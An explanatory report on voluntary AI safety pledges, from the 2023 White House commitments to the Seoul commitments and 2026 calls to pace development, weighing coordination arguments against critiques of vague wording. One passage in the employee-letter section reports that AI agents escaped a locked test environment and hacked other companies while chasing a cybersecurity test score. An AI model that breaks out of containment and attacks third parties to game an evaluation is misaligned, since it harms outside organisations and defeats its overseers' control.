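# Voluntary pledges and the safety race between rival AI companies

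## The 2023 pledges and the race between AI companies

On 21 July 2023, seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful models for dangers, guard them against theft and tell the public what the models could and could not do. Governments and companies usually call such a pledge a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise by a company to follow a safety practice that no law requires. The seven companies were competing to build stronger models, and people have argued ever since about whether a shared promise can change how rivals behave.

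### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Frontier models can handle many kinds of task, from answering questions to writing computer code, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. A model that leads one summer may be ordinary by the next. In mid-2023 the leaders included GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic, PaLM 2 from Google and Titan from Amazon. These are the examples in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the July pledges.

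In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien divide the seven signatories into established technology giants (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and AI labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection). Some of them were partners as well as competitors. Microsoft, for example, had added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Meta let anyone download and modify some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signatories were more reluctant to do so, sometimes citing the risk of misuse.

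### What a safety practice costs

Much of the burden of safety testing is the time it takes. In red-teaming, a common practice, testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. A company that takes this seriously brings in specialists in fields such as biology or computer security to try to get dangerous help from a model before customers can use it. While they work, the company earns nothing from the model, and a competitor may release its own.

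Safety work also takes people and computing power. Engineers who protect a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that encode what the model can do, are not building the next model. Safety tests and research use the same scarce chips that companies need to train new systems. Sometimes safety also means limiting a feature that customers want. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help both those who defend a network and those who attack it, so a cautious company may limit that ability and lose some of the defenders' business.

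A company has to weigh these costs against benefits that go largely to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, where the victims bear the harm and the company that built the system may have too little reason to spend money on preventing it. The report adds that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. Economists have modelled this effect for years, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism. Companies also have some incentives to reduce risk. In a comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one contributor expects developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979, because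 it would provoke public and regulatory backlash.

### Races to the bottom

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the companies' situation as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in their own interest not to. One of the paper's examples is pollution by companies.

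Suppose several dye works share a river, and their owners all live downstream and want clean water. Filters are expensive, so an owner who installs one has to charge more for cloth, loses customers to the other works, and finds the river nearly as dirty as before. So nobody installs one. Even if every works started with a filter, the owners could stop using them. One switches off the filter to cut prices, a second does the same to keep customers, and others do it early because they expect to be undercut. In the end, they all sell about as much cloth as they did at the start, and the river is dirty.

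That unravelling is a race to the bottom, in which each AI company cuts safety because it fears that its rivals will. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company spends less on safety, the others feel pressure to match it, and all of them end up with less safety than they wanted and in much the same competitive positions as before. The pressure is strongest when a competitor announces a breakthrough, because the others want to respond quickly with their own releases and may cut short their planned safety tests.

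Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out that some collective action problems between companies benefit the public. Sellers would all gain by agreeing to keep prices high, for example, but customers benefit when sellers fail to agree. They consider a race on safety harmful if it leaves AI systems both less safe than is best for society and less safe than the companies themselves would prefer. Cooperation to avoid such a race can therefore help the public, unlike an agreement to keep prices high.

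### From the May meeting to the July announcement

Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four companies on 4 May 2023: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company Alphabet. President Biden dropped by the meeting. According to the White House readout (2023), they discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to check that the systems were safe, and how to secure them against attack. Officials and executives agreed that safeguards needed more work, and the executives promised to stay in contact with the administration. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) told the companies that they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, and that she and Biden were ready to support new legislation.

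The announcement came eleven weeks later, on Friday 21 July. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had now joined the four companies from the May meeting. "We must be clear eyed and vigilant" about the threats from emerging technologies, Biden said, in words that WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) records. The seven companies made eight pledges:

1. to red-team their models, with testers from inside and outside the company;
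2. to share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. to protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders;
4. to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards;
5. to give users a way of recognising AI-generated sound and images;
6. to report publicly what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them;
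7. to give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. to develop frontier AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

Pledges that mentioned particular models covered only future models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended to keep the pledges until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Officials presented them as a first step and said that the administration was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. The administration had already consulted twenty other governments, according to the copy of the White House fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the company's vice president Anna Makanju similarly described the pledges as contributing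 "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws.

### The Forum and the second group

In the pledge on sharing information, each company had promised to establish or join a body for developing common safety standards with others. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint statement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), set out a programme for its first year. The Forum would identify good safety practices, coordinate research, build a public library of tests for frontier models, and set up secure channels for companies and governments to share information about risks. An advisory board would help guide its strategy, and the founders would write its charter and fund it.

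Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models and could show a strong commitment to their safety. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders, but Ee and O'Brien thought these three could still share information with the others in a more limited way.

On 12 September 2023 eight more companies made pledges at the White House. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. This brought the number of signatories to fifteen and extended the pledges well beyond the makers of the leading models. Nvidia, for instance, was best known for the chips that other companies used to train their models. The headings of the eight pledges stayed much the same, but the scope changed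 to suit the new group. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), defines the scope relative to each company's own most advanced model instead of the best in the industry.

### Seoul, May 2024

The next large round of pledges came on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. All seven signatories of July 2023 took part, as did Cohere and IBM from the September group. The newcomers were Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu.ai.

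In Seoul the companies affirmed all eight practices on the July 2023 list, and each took on a new obligation to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework specifies the safeguards a company will apply when its models reach stated capability levels. One threshold in OpenAI's framework, for example, is the ability to give a person with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

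AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which required companies to say which risks they considered intolerable and how they would avoid them. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below an intolerable level. The Seoul definition of frontier AI was also wider than the Forum's, because it included models that match the most advanced existing ones, while the Forum had counted only models that exceed them.

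Some companies had such policies before Seoul, the earliest dating from September 2023. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

### Three views of the pledges

Supporters of shared pledges, including people at Anthropic and OpenAI, argue that when leading companies make the same public promise, each can adopt a costly safety practice without falling behind the others. Critics reply that the pledges were too vague to bind anyone and that only enforceable rules are enough. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, called for such rules within days of the pledges in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Others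 object to the coordination itself, because competitors who meet to agree on safety may also agree on things that profit them at the public's expense. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors for this reason.

Part of this disagreement is about what companies want. A credible promise from rivals may be all a company needs if it would gladly be careful as long as they were too, but a company that would rather pull ahead could do so while its rivals wait. The camps also disagree about whether the signatories have kept their promises since 2023, and about what they did when a rival moved first. Other disputes concern how far competitors can cooperate on testing and security before they restrict competition in ways that hurt customers, and whether outside inspectors or legislation could hold a company to a promise it regrets.

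## The case that shared pledges let careful companies keep pace

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In 2018, five years before the White House pledges, OpenAI published a Charter setting out the principles it meant to follow while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of the work might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project".

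The company left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. If the leading company spends six months on testing, a competitor a few weeks behind could overtake it. If that competitor instead withdraws and lends its engineers, the leader gets its six months and some extra help, and doesn't have to promise anything in return. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed the clause and the cap on investors' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

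The promise applied only at the end of the race, and the Charter named nobody to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough. A company that considers itself the most careful in the field may never meet a rival it thinks worth helping. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, which gave it a reason to compete hard until then. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026 without the promise to step aside.

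### Why markets, courts and regulators may not be enough

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, cited the clause a year later in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They also asked why AI companies should need to cooperate at all. Drug makers also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not always race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that customers, courts and regulators make companies in older industries pay for more of the harm they cause. They expected pressure from all three to be weaker in AI.

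Customers can punish a company for an unsafe product only if they can tell that it is unsafe. Most buyers of a complex AI system can't, just as an airline passenger can't inspect the software that helps fly the plane. They could wait to see which systems fail, but some failures may be impossible to reverse. Developers can also misjudge the danger, because they don't fully understand how their models reach decisions and can't test every possible input.

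Lawsuits work best when the victims can identify who harmed them and the culprit can pay. If AI-generated material makes people trust online information less, it will be hard to blame any one company. A catastrophe might cost more than a company or its insurer could pay, so the company has reason to give the worst outcomes too little weight. Many of the victims may also be people who never bought the product, such as defendants harmed by biased software that a court uses to help decide whom to release before trial.

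Regulators could fill some of these gaps, but they need to understand the technology, and they may act too late. A company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. Badly designed rules can even increase the danger. All these problems would get worse if progress came in sudden jumps, because a company with a huge lead would have less to fear from unhappy customers or courts.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledged that latecomers sometimes do better, since they can learn from the pioneer's research and from how the market responds. If that happens in AI, companies gain less from speed and a race to the bottom is less likely. They also assumed that companies care only about profit. They did not believe this, but wanted to study a bad case.

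### What makes cooperation likelier

A company cooperates, in the sense that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield use, if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work. It can go on competing over everything else. They identify five conditions that make a company more willing to do this:

- **High trust:** it thinks its rivals are likely to be careful too.
- **Shared upside:** it gains a lot if everyone is careful.
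- **Low exposure:** it loses little if it is careful and its rivals are not.
- **Low advantage:** it gains little by cutting safety while its rivals stay careful.
- **Shared downside:** it does badly if everyone cuts safety.

An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a company values the result at 10 if it and its only rival both test thoroughly, at −4 if it tests alone, at 8 if only the rival tests, and at 0 if neither does. Testing is then the better choice only if the company thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to test. If something reduces the loss from testing alone from 4 to 1, any likelihood above one-third is enough. But if cutting safety gave the company a better result whatever the rival did, trusting the rival would not make testing the better choice.

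On this account, a shared pledge works mainly by building trust. It is a coordination device, meaning anything that leads each party to expect the others to act in a certain way and so makes it safer to do the same. A pledge can work without changing the payoffs, as long as it makes a company more confident about its rival. Trust can also build on itself, because a company that shows it trusts a rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back, and a loss of trust can spread in the same way.

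The three researchers proposed four strategies. The first was to correct false beliefs, including the belief that rivals don't share one's concerns. They thought public statements could help, and cited the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose many signatories committed to avoiding an arms race. The second was joint research on problems such as safety and security, within the limits of antitrust law. The third was for companies to let outsiders see more of their work, for instance by inviting visitors, explaining why they had released a model or paying people who find flaws. If rivals open up gradually, each has less to gain from cheating at any one stage. The fourth was for governments, customers and others to penalise careless companies and reward careful ones, with anything from public praise to early access to the newest computing hardware.

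Several of the July 2023 pledges, such as those on sharing information and on outside reports of flaws, seem to apply these ideas. The 2019 analysis gives a reason such promises might matter even without penalties, but it doesn't show that they are strong enough to change a company's behavior.

### Anthropic's two arguments

Anthropic combined this kind of cooperation with a different idea about competition. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), the company said it expected AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps beginning within the decade, and was not confident that this would go well. That raises the question of why a worried company would build the technology at all.

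In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls the chief executive answering that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. A careful company could therefore reduce the risk from the whole industry. Rivals could adopt the safety methods it published, and its good practices would attract talented people and encourage other companies to match them. Amodei calls this a race to the top, which he says doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

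That argument does not require a rival to promise anything, but OpenAI's leaders were talking more directly about collective action at the time. In May 2023, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for a degree of coordination among the leading developers, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, a Romanian news report. They suggested that a government-led project or a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capability could provide it.

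In 2023 Anthropic made pledges both jointly with other companies and on its own, and it also asked for laws, which could bind rivals that had promised nothing. In July it joined the shared pledges at the White House. That month Amodei also submitted testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which he later cited as an example of the company's support for well-considered regulation. In September Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that it has since rewritten. The policy was a promise about Anthropic's own models, and other developers were free to copy or ignore it.

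The two arguments are in tension, though people often treat them as one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield want companies to stop competing by cutting safety. Anthropic wants to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", as Amodei (2026) puts it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A practice that every company has promised to follow no longer helps any of them stand out. The two aims can still be compatible over time if one company tries a new practice, others copy it to keep up, and a shared pledge then discourages them all from dropping it.

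### Four ways a pledge could change behaviour

Shared pledges can give a company some assurance that its rivals will be careful too. Suppose two companies have models almost ready for release, and each would like six more weeks of testing. Neither knows what the other will do, and each expects to lose customers if it waits, so both release early. If both publicly promise to finish the tests, each has some reason to expect the other to take the same six weeks. Waiting still costs money, but neither expects to fall behind by waiting. If both keep their word, the next promise is easier to believe.

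Anthropic made a conditional offer of this kind in June 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Felstead, an antitrust researcher, contrasts this with a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every lab to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow. The assurance argument predicts this outcome, but companies that simply didn't want to pause would have behaved the same way.

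A shared pledge can give careful companies a common standard. Companies that all mean to be careful can still disagree about what that involves. One might hire outside testers while another relies on its own staff, and each may suspect the other of cutting corners. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield acknowledge that when an agreement is unclear, companies may be unable to tell whether someone has broken it. If companies all promise to let outsiders test each new model, engineers can plan for the tests and rivals can check whether they took place. Once most companies allow such tests, the rest will be under pressure to explain why they don't.

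A standard can also begin inside one company. In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI had started writing safety cases (reasoned arguments that an activity is safe enough) before training runs it expected to make a model much more capable. He hoped other companies would build on the approach and develop their own, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

A public promise to run a test makes skipping it riskier for a company, because an employee or a journalist can point out that the company broke its word. The company may then lose customers and staff, or provoke stricter regulation. If it expects these consequences to outweigh what it would save by skipping the test, it will keep the promise, and rivals who understand this can rely on the promise a little more.

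A broken pledge can hurt a company's reputation only if somebody finds out, so Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think openness is essential if reputation is to support cooperation. Concern for reputation is therefore more likely to make a company keep a visible promise, such as publishing a report, than one about the guards and passwords that protect a model's weights. The three also cite research suggesting that the link between safety failures and damage to a company's reputation may be less simple than people suppose.

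Amodei's main example of the race to the top comes from hiring. He says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, X. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Those companies then learn that they lost someone they wanted to hire because of their own practices. Once a few recruits have done this, Amodei writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

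This is a plausible account of how a practice could spread without anyone planning it, and Amodei compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. But he is a chief executive describing his own company's influence. He doesn't identify the practices or the rivals, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The effect presumably depends on what recruits know and care about, so a useful but dull safeguard may not attract them.

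Amodei also admits that although a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, it speeds up the field by staying in the lead. OpenAI faced much the same problem in 2018, when it decided that safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. In both cases, the plan for making the race safer requires the careful company to stay near the front.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down together

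By July 2026 the argument had spread well beyond the companies' leaders. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score well on a cybersecurity test. Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing capability growth, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

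A week after the disclosure, employees of competing companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Experts explained to Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

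A first-day copy of the open letter's signatory list, in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff account for 533 of the entries, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the total soon reached 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

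Seventy signatories added public comments, and several restated the case for coordination. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt competition was forcing all the companies to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. His colleague Jeff Klingner thought coordination would become possible once people at companies in both China and the United States could see that the others wanted to slow down too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish this common knowledge. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

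Other signatories doubted that the companies could manage it themselves. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments alone, and called for binding regulation. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, didn't see how competition between companies alone could produce a solution, a view that is hard to reconcile with relying on a race to the top. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought coordination among American companies might be straightforward, but saw rivalry with China as a much larger problem.

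The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies feel the pressure that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described in 2019. It is weaker evidence about pledges. The signatories chose to take part and don't represent all employees, and they asked for a set of tools with government support, which goes further than another round of pledges.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman made the assurance argument in nearly its purest form in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to keep competing commercially while working together on standards for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argued that shared standards would allow progress to continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage".

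They proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which could change as people became better at controlling it. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The requirement at the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI favoured measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. As a step towards a shared measure, it also published its own progress on perplexity, although the figures were commercially sensitive.

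Altman and Brockman complained that they increasingly had to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. In September OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", which they did not quantify. The pause supports their claim that caution can put a company at a disadvantage, but it also shows that a company can sometimes hold back without assurance from its rivals. OpenAI paused after its agents had caused serious security incidents, when continuing would also have been risky.

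In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to leave the race for the sake of one careful rival. Eight years later, its leaders proposed instead that all the leading companies stay in the race under the same limits. They ended the proposal with a pledge they thought every frontier lab should be willing to make: never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its own future.

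### What needs an agreement

In September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic could act alone in admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company, and Anthropic committed to doing so. But he thought that companies in democratic countries would have to coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where this raised legal difficulties. He has since proposed legislation. Altman put more emphasis on what companies could do immediately. According to The Free Press Journal, he said that they didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to start earning the public's confidence.

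A company can put pressure on its rivals through recruits and customers by example alone, since this pressure depends on the company being visibly different from them. Reputation can also hold a company to a promise that no other company has made. A common standard can spread by imitation, as Altman hopes safety cases will, but companies that want the same threshold to apply to everyone at once have to agree on it.

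Assurance depends most on what rivals do. For a cheap practice, companies may only need to make matching promises separately and watch whether the others keep them. For a long halt in development, a company would probably want a firm commitment and a way to check it. Felstead points out that a company that pauses unilaterally has made no agreement with anyone, but achieves little. Commitments, duties to notify one another, verification and penalties for cheating could make a joint pause more effective, but they would also be evidence that competitors had agreed to restrict output.

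## The case that the 2023 pledges were too vague to bind anyone

A shared promise reassures competitors only if they can tell when one of them has broken it. Critics of the July 2023 pledges argue that most of the text is too vague for anyone to tell. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no "decidable criteria" in the roughly three-page document for judging whether a company had done enough. Whether the criticism is fair depends on the pledges' wording. The four of the eight pledges that matter most to a safety race cover testing, sharing information, protecting model weights and reporting to the public.

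### What would break each pledge

Under the testing pledge, companies would develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of the models it covered. They would draw on independent experts and give "significant attention" to a list of dangers, including help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and models that can copy themselves. A company that released such a model without any outside testing would break the promise. Less flagrant cases are arguable, because the text sets no minimum number of testers or hours and leaves each company to decide which releases are major. The pledge doesn't require tests for a model that a company uses only internally.

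The pledges are even unclear about whether testing must come before release. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the White House fact sheet line by line in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the fact sheet, companies commit to testing their systems "before their release". The numbered pledge contains no such words, although the document's introduction describes a duty to make products safe before the public gets them. Ee and O'Brien add that outsiders might test an early version that the company then changes, and that the company's senior managers don't have to see the results before deciding on a release. Anyone other than the testers and the company's staff would have to judge how thorough the testing had been from what the company chose to publish.

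The pledge on sharing information opens with the words "Work toward". Its only definite requirement is to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing common standards, and it sets no deadline. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has joined a forum, but not what it shares there. The pledge provides only that the forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, so a company could attend every meeting, withhold its most worrying discovery and still keep its promise. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. Wang and colleagues credited all sixteen with joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, but couldn't tell whether members shared information about risks there.

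The wording on model weights is more concrete. Companies "will treat" unreleased weights as core intellectual property, give access only to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect disloyal insiders and keep the weights somewhere "appropriately secure". A company that let any employee copy its weights would break this promise. However, the standard for the insider programme is the protection that a company gives its other valuable secrets, so a company with lax security everywhere could meet it. Outsiders would probably learn of a failure only after a theft or a leak, and companies have a good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves. Tim Fist of CNAS wanted some way for companies to prove that they had done enough, because a safeguard that exists on paper may not work in practice.

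The pledge also did little about weights that companies release deliberately. According to the fact sheet, companies agreed that weights should be released only when they intended it and had considered the security risks. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, called this line a "gaping hole". Meta released Llama 2 in the week of the announcement, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

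Public reporting is the easiest of the four to check. Companies "commit to publish reports" on significant new models, covering safety tests, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Anyone can see when a model comes out and no report follows. But the text sets no deadline, so people could disagree about whether a report published three months after the model breaks the promise. A company may also leave out tests of dangerous capabilities if it thinks publishing them would be irresponsible. A reader who finds no results on biological weapons can't tell whether the company withheld them out of caution or never ran the tests.

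### Which models, and for how long

Five of the eight pledges, including those on testing, weights and reporting, applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Fist pointed out that this excluded every system no more capable than GPT-4, as well as specialised systems without its breadth. The text includes no measure of overall power. A company whose new model was better than GPT-4 at coding but worse at biology would have to decide for itself whether these pledges applied.

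The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the pledges cover any later model that beats GPT-4. If it refers to the time of each release, they cover only models that beat every existing one, and a company that matches the leader a month later doesn't have to test its model or report on it. On that reading, the pledges would exempt the companies with the most reason to hurry. The September 2023 version avoids this problem by comparing a new model with the same company's previous best. It still leaves out cheaper models that are less capable than the previous best, however many people use them.

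The pledges were due to end when regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but nobody was assigned to decide whether a law was similar enough. The text also doesn't specify whether a state or European law would count. Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023) described the pledges as a "bridge" to government action. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, thought the wording understandable but warned that American legislation might take a long time. They wanted companies to set themselves stricter rules than they expected from lawmakers.

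President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody cancelled the companies' pledges. It is hard to say what their survival means when nobody is responsible for checking on them and they have no end date.

### What the document left out

The 2023 pledges set no capability thresholds, named no outside verifier and included no penalty. EPIC noted within days that the White House had announced no way to hold the companies accountable. Some of the pledges called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that they didn't specify who would audit the technology. In an interview quoted by DailyAI, Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, promised to "use every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the pledges, but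 he would first have had to show that a company had broken one.

Others at the time made more specific proposals. Eitel (2023), a former Nike executive, wanted to give companies 90 days to commit to an action plan and to fine them for missed deadlines. Morar and Trivedi suggested target dates for public reports and watermarks, independent audits, and consequences that companies and civil society groups would agree on.

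The 2023 pledges did not require companies to delay a release, which is the most serious omission for companies in a race. Suppose testers find that a new model gives amateurs real help in making a dangerous pathogen. The company could report that it had tested for biological risks, withhold the details because publishing them would be irresponsible, and release the model on the planned date. It would arguably have kept its pledges to test and to report. In the Seoul pledges of 2024, companies filled this gap on paper by promising not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks tolerable.

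### What rivals can learn from a vague promise

Vague wording especially weakens the argument that shared pledges create trust between competitors. If a careless company can truthfully say it is keeping a pledge, its rivals learn very little from that statement.

Two hypothetical companies are each about to release a new frontier model. Company A hires twenty outside specialists for eight weeks at $1,500 a day each, which costs $1.2 million. The specialists test a nearly finished version, with and without its safeguards, and the company postpones the release until it has fixed the problems they find. Company B hires four specialists for two days at the same rate, which costs $12,000. They test an early version through an ordinary chat window, while the company's own staff cover the remaining risks on the list, and Company B releases the model on schedule.

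Suppose company A spends a hundred times as much as company B on testers and loses two months of sales. Both can announce that independent experts red-teamed their model, and B hasn't clearly broken the pledge. Critics could say that B failed to give the dangers "significant attention", and B could answer that its own staff had done so. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection, called red-teaming "a pretty significant commitment" in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023). That is true of what A did, but A can cut the tests for its next model to B's level and make the same announcement.

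An announcement of external testing is less reassuring when a larger share of careless companies could truthfully make it. Suppose company A will keep testing thoroughly only if it thinks its rival B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, and it starts by putting the chance at one-half. Suppose also that a thorough company always announces external testing. If the pledge is worded so loosely that nine in ten careless companies can truthfully announce it too, B's announcement raises A's estimate only to about 53 per cent, and A cuts its tests. If the pledge specifies the version, the access and the time that testers must have, perhaps only one in five careless companies could make the claim. B's announcement would then raise A's estimate to about 83 per cent, and A would keep testing thoroughly. The numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them.

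Vague terms also make it harder to respond to a breach. If companies agree on what counts as cheating, they can expose a cheat or stop holding back themselves, and that threat gives each a reason to comply. Without such agreement, a careless company can insist that it has kept its word, and a careful one may mistake an honest difference of interpretation for cheating and cut its own tests in response. Hosseini warned in *Big Tech’s voluntary commitment to responsible AI offers false assurances* that companies could interpret the pledges differently. In the Press Herald copy of the article, he expected companies to be most tempted by a lax interpretation where a strict one would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

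Wang's team had the same difficulty when it scored the sixteen signatories, which earned an average of 53 per cent of the available points. The team split the eight pledges into thirty items, each a direct quotation from the text, and two researchers independently scored every company on every item. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. The team considers this substantial agreement, though each item had only two possible scores, so two people who awarded half the points at random would agree about half the time. The team names ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, along with differences in how much detail the companies had published. Competitors with money at stake would presumably agree less often than two colleagues did.

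The promise to protect children was especially hard to score. Meta received the point for working with two organisations that fight child abuse, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Cases like this led the researchers to question whether such general pledges mean anything.

### The ban on deceptive practices

A company can still face legal trouble for breaking a voluntary promise. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers. The law firm Kelley Drye, in its response to the announcement, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, says the FTC could therefore enforce the pledges. The promise can appear in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public speech. State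 authorities have almost identical powers.

The FTC had already enforced promises to follow voluntary principles. It brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two schemes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. It also challenged companies that claimed to follow the advertising industry's own code. In July 2023 the AI companies' representatives publicly affirmed their pledges at the White House, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also wrote about them on their websites. The FTC could therefore easily show that the companies had made the pledges.

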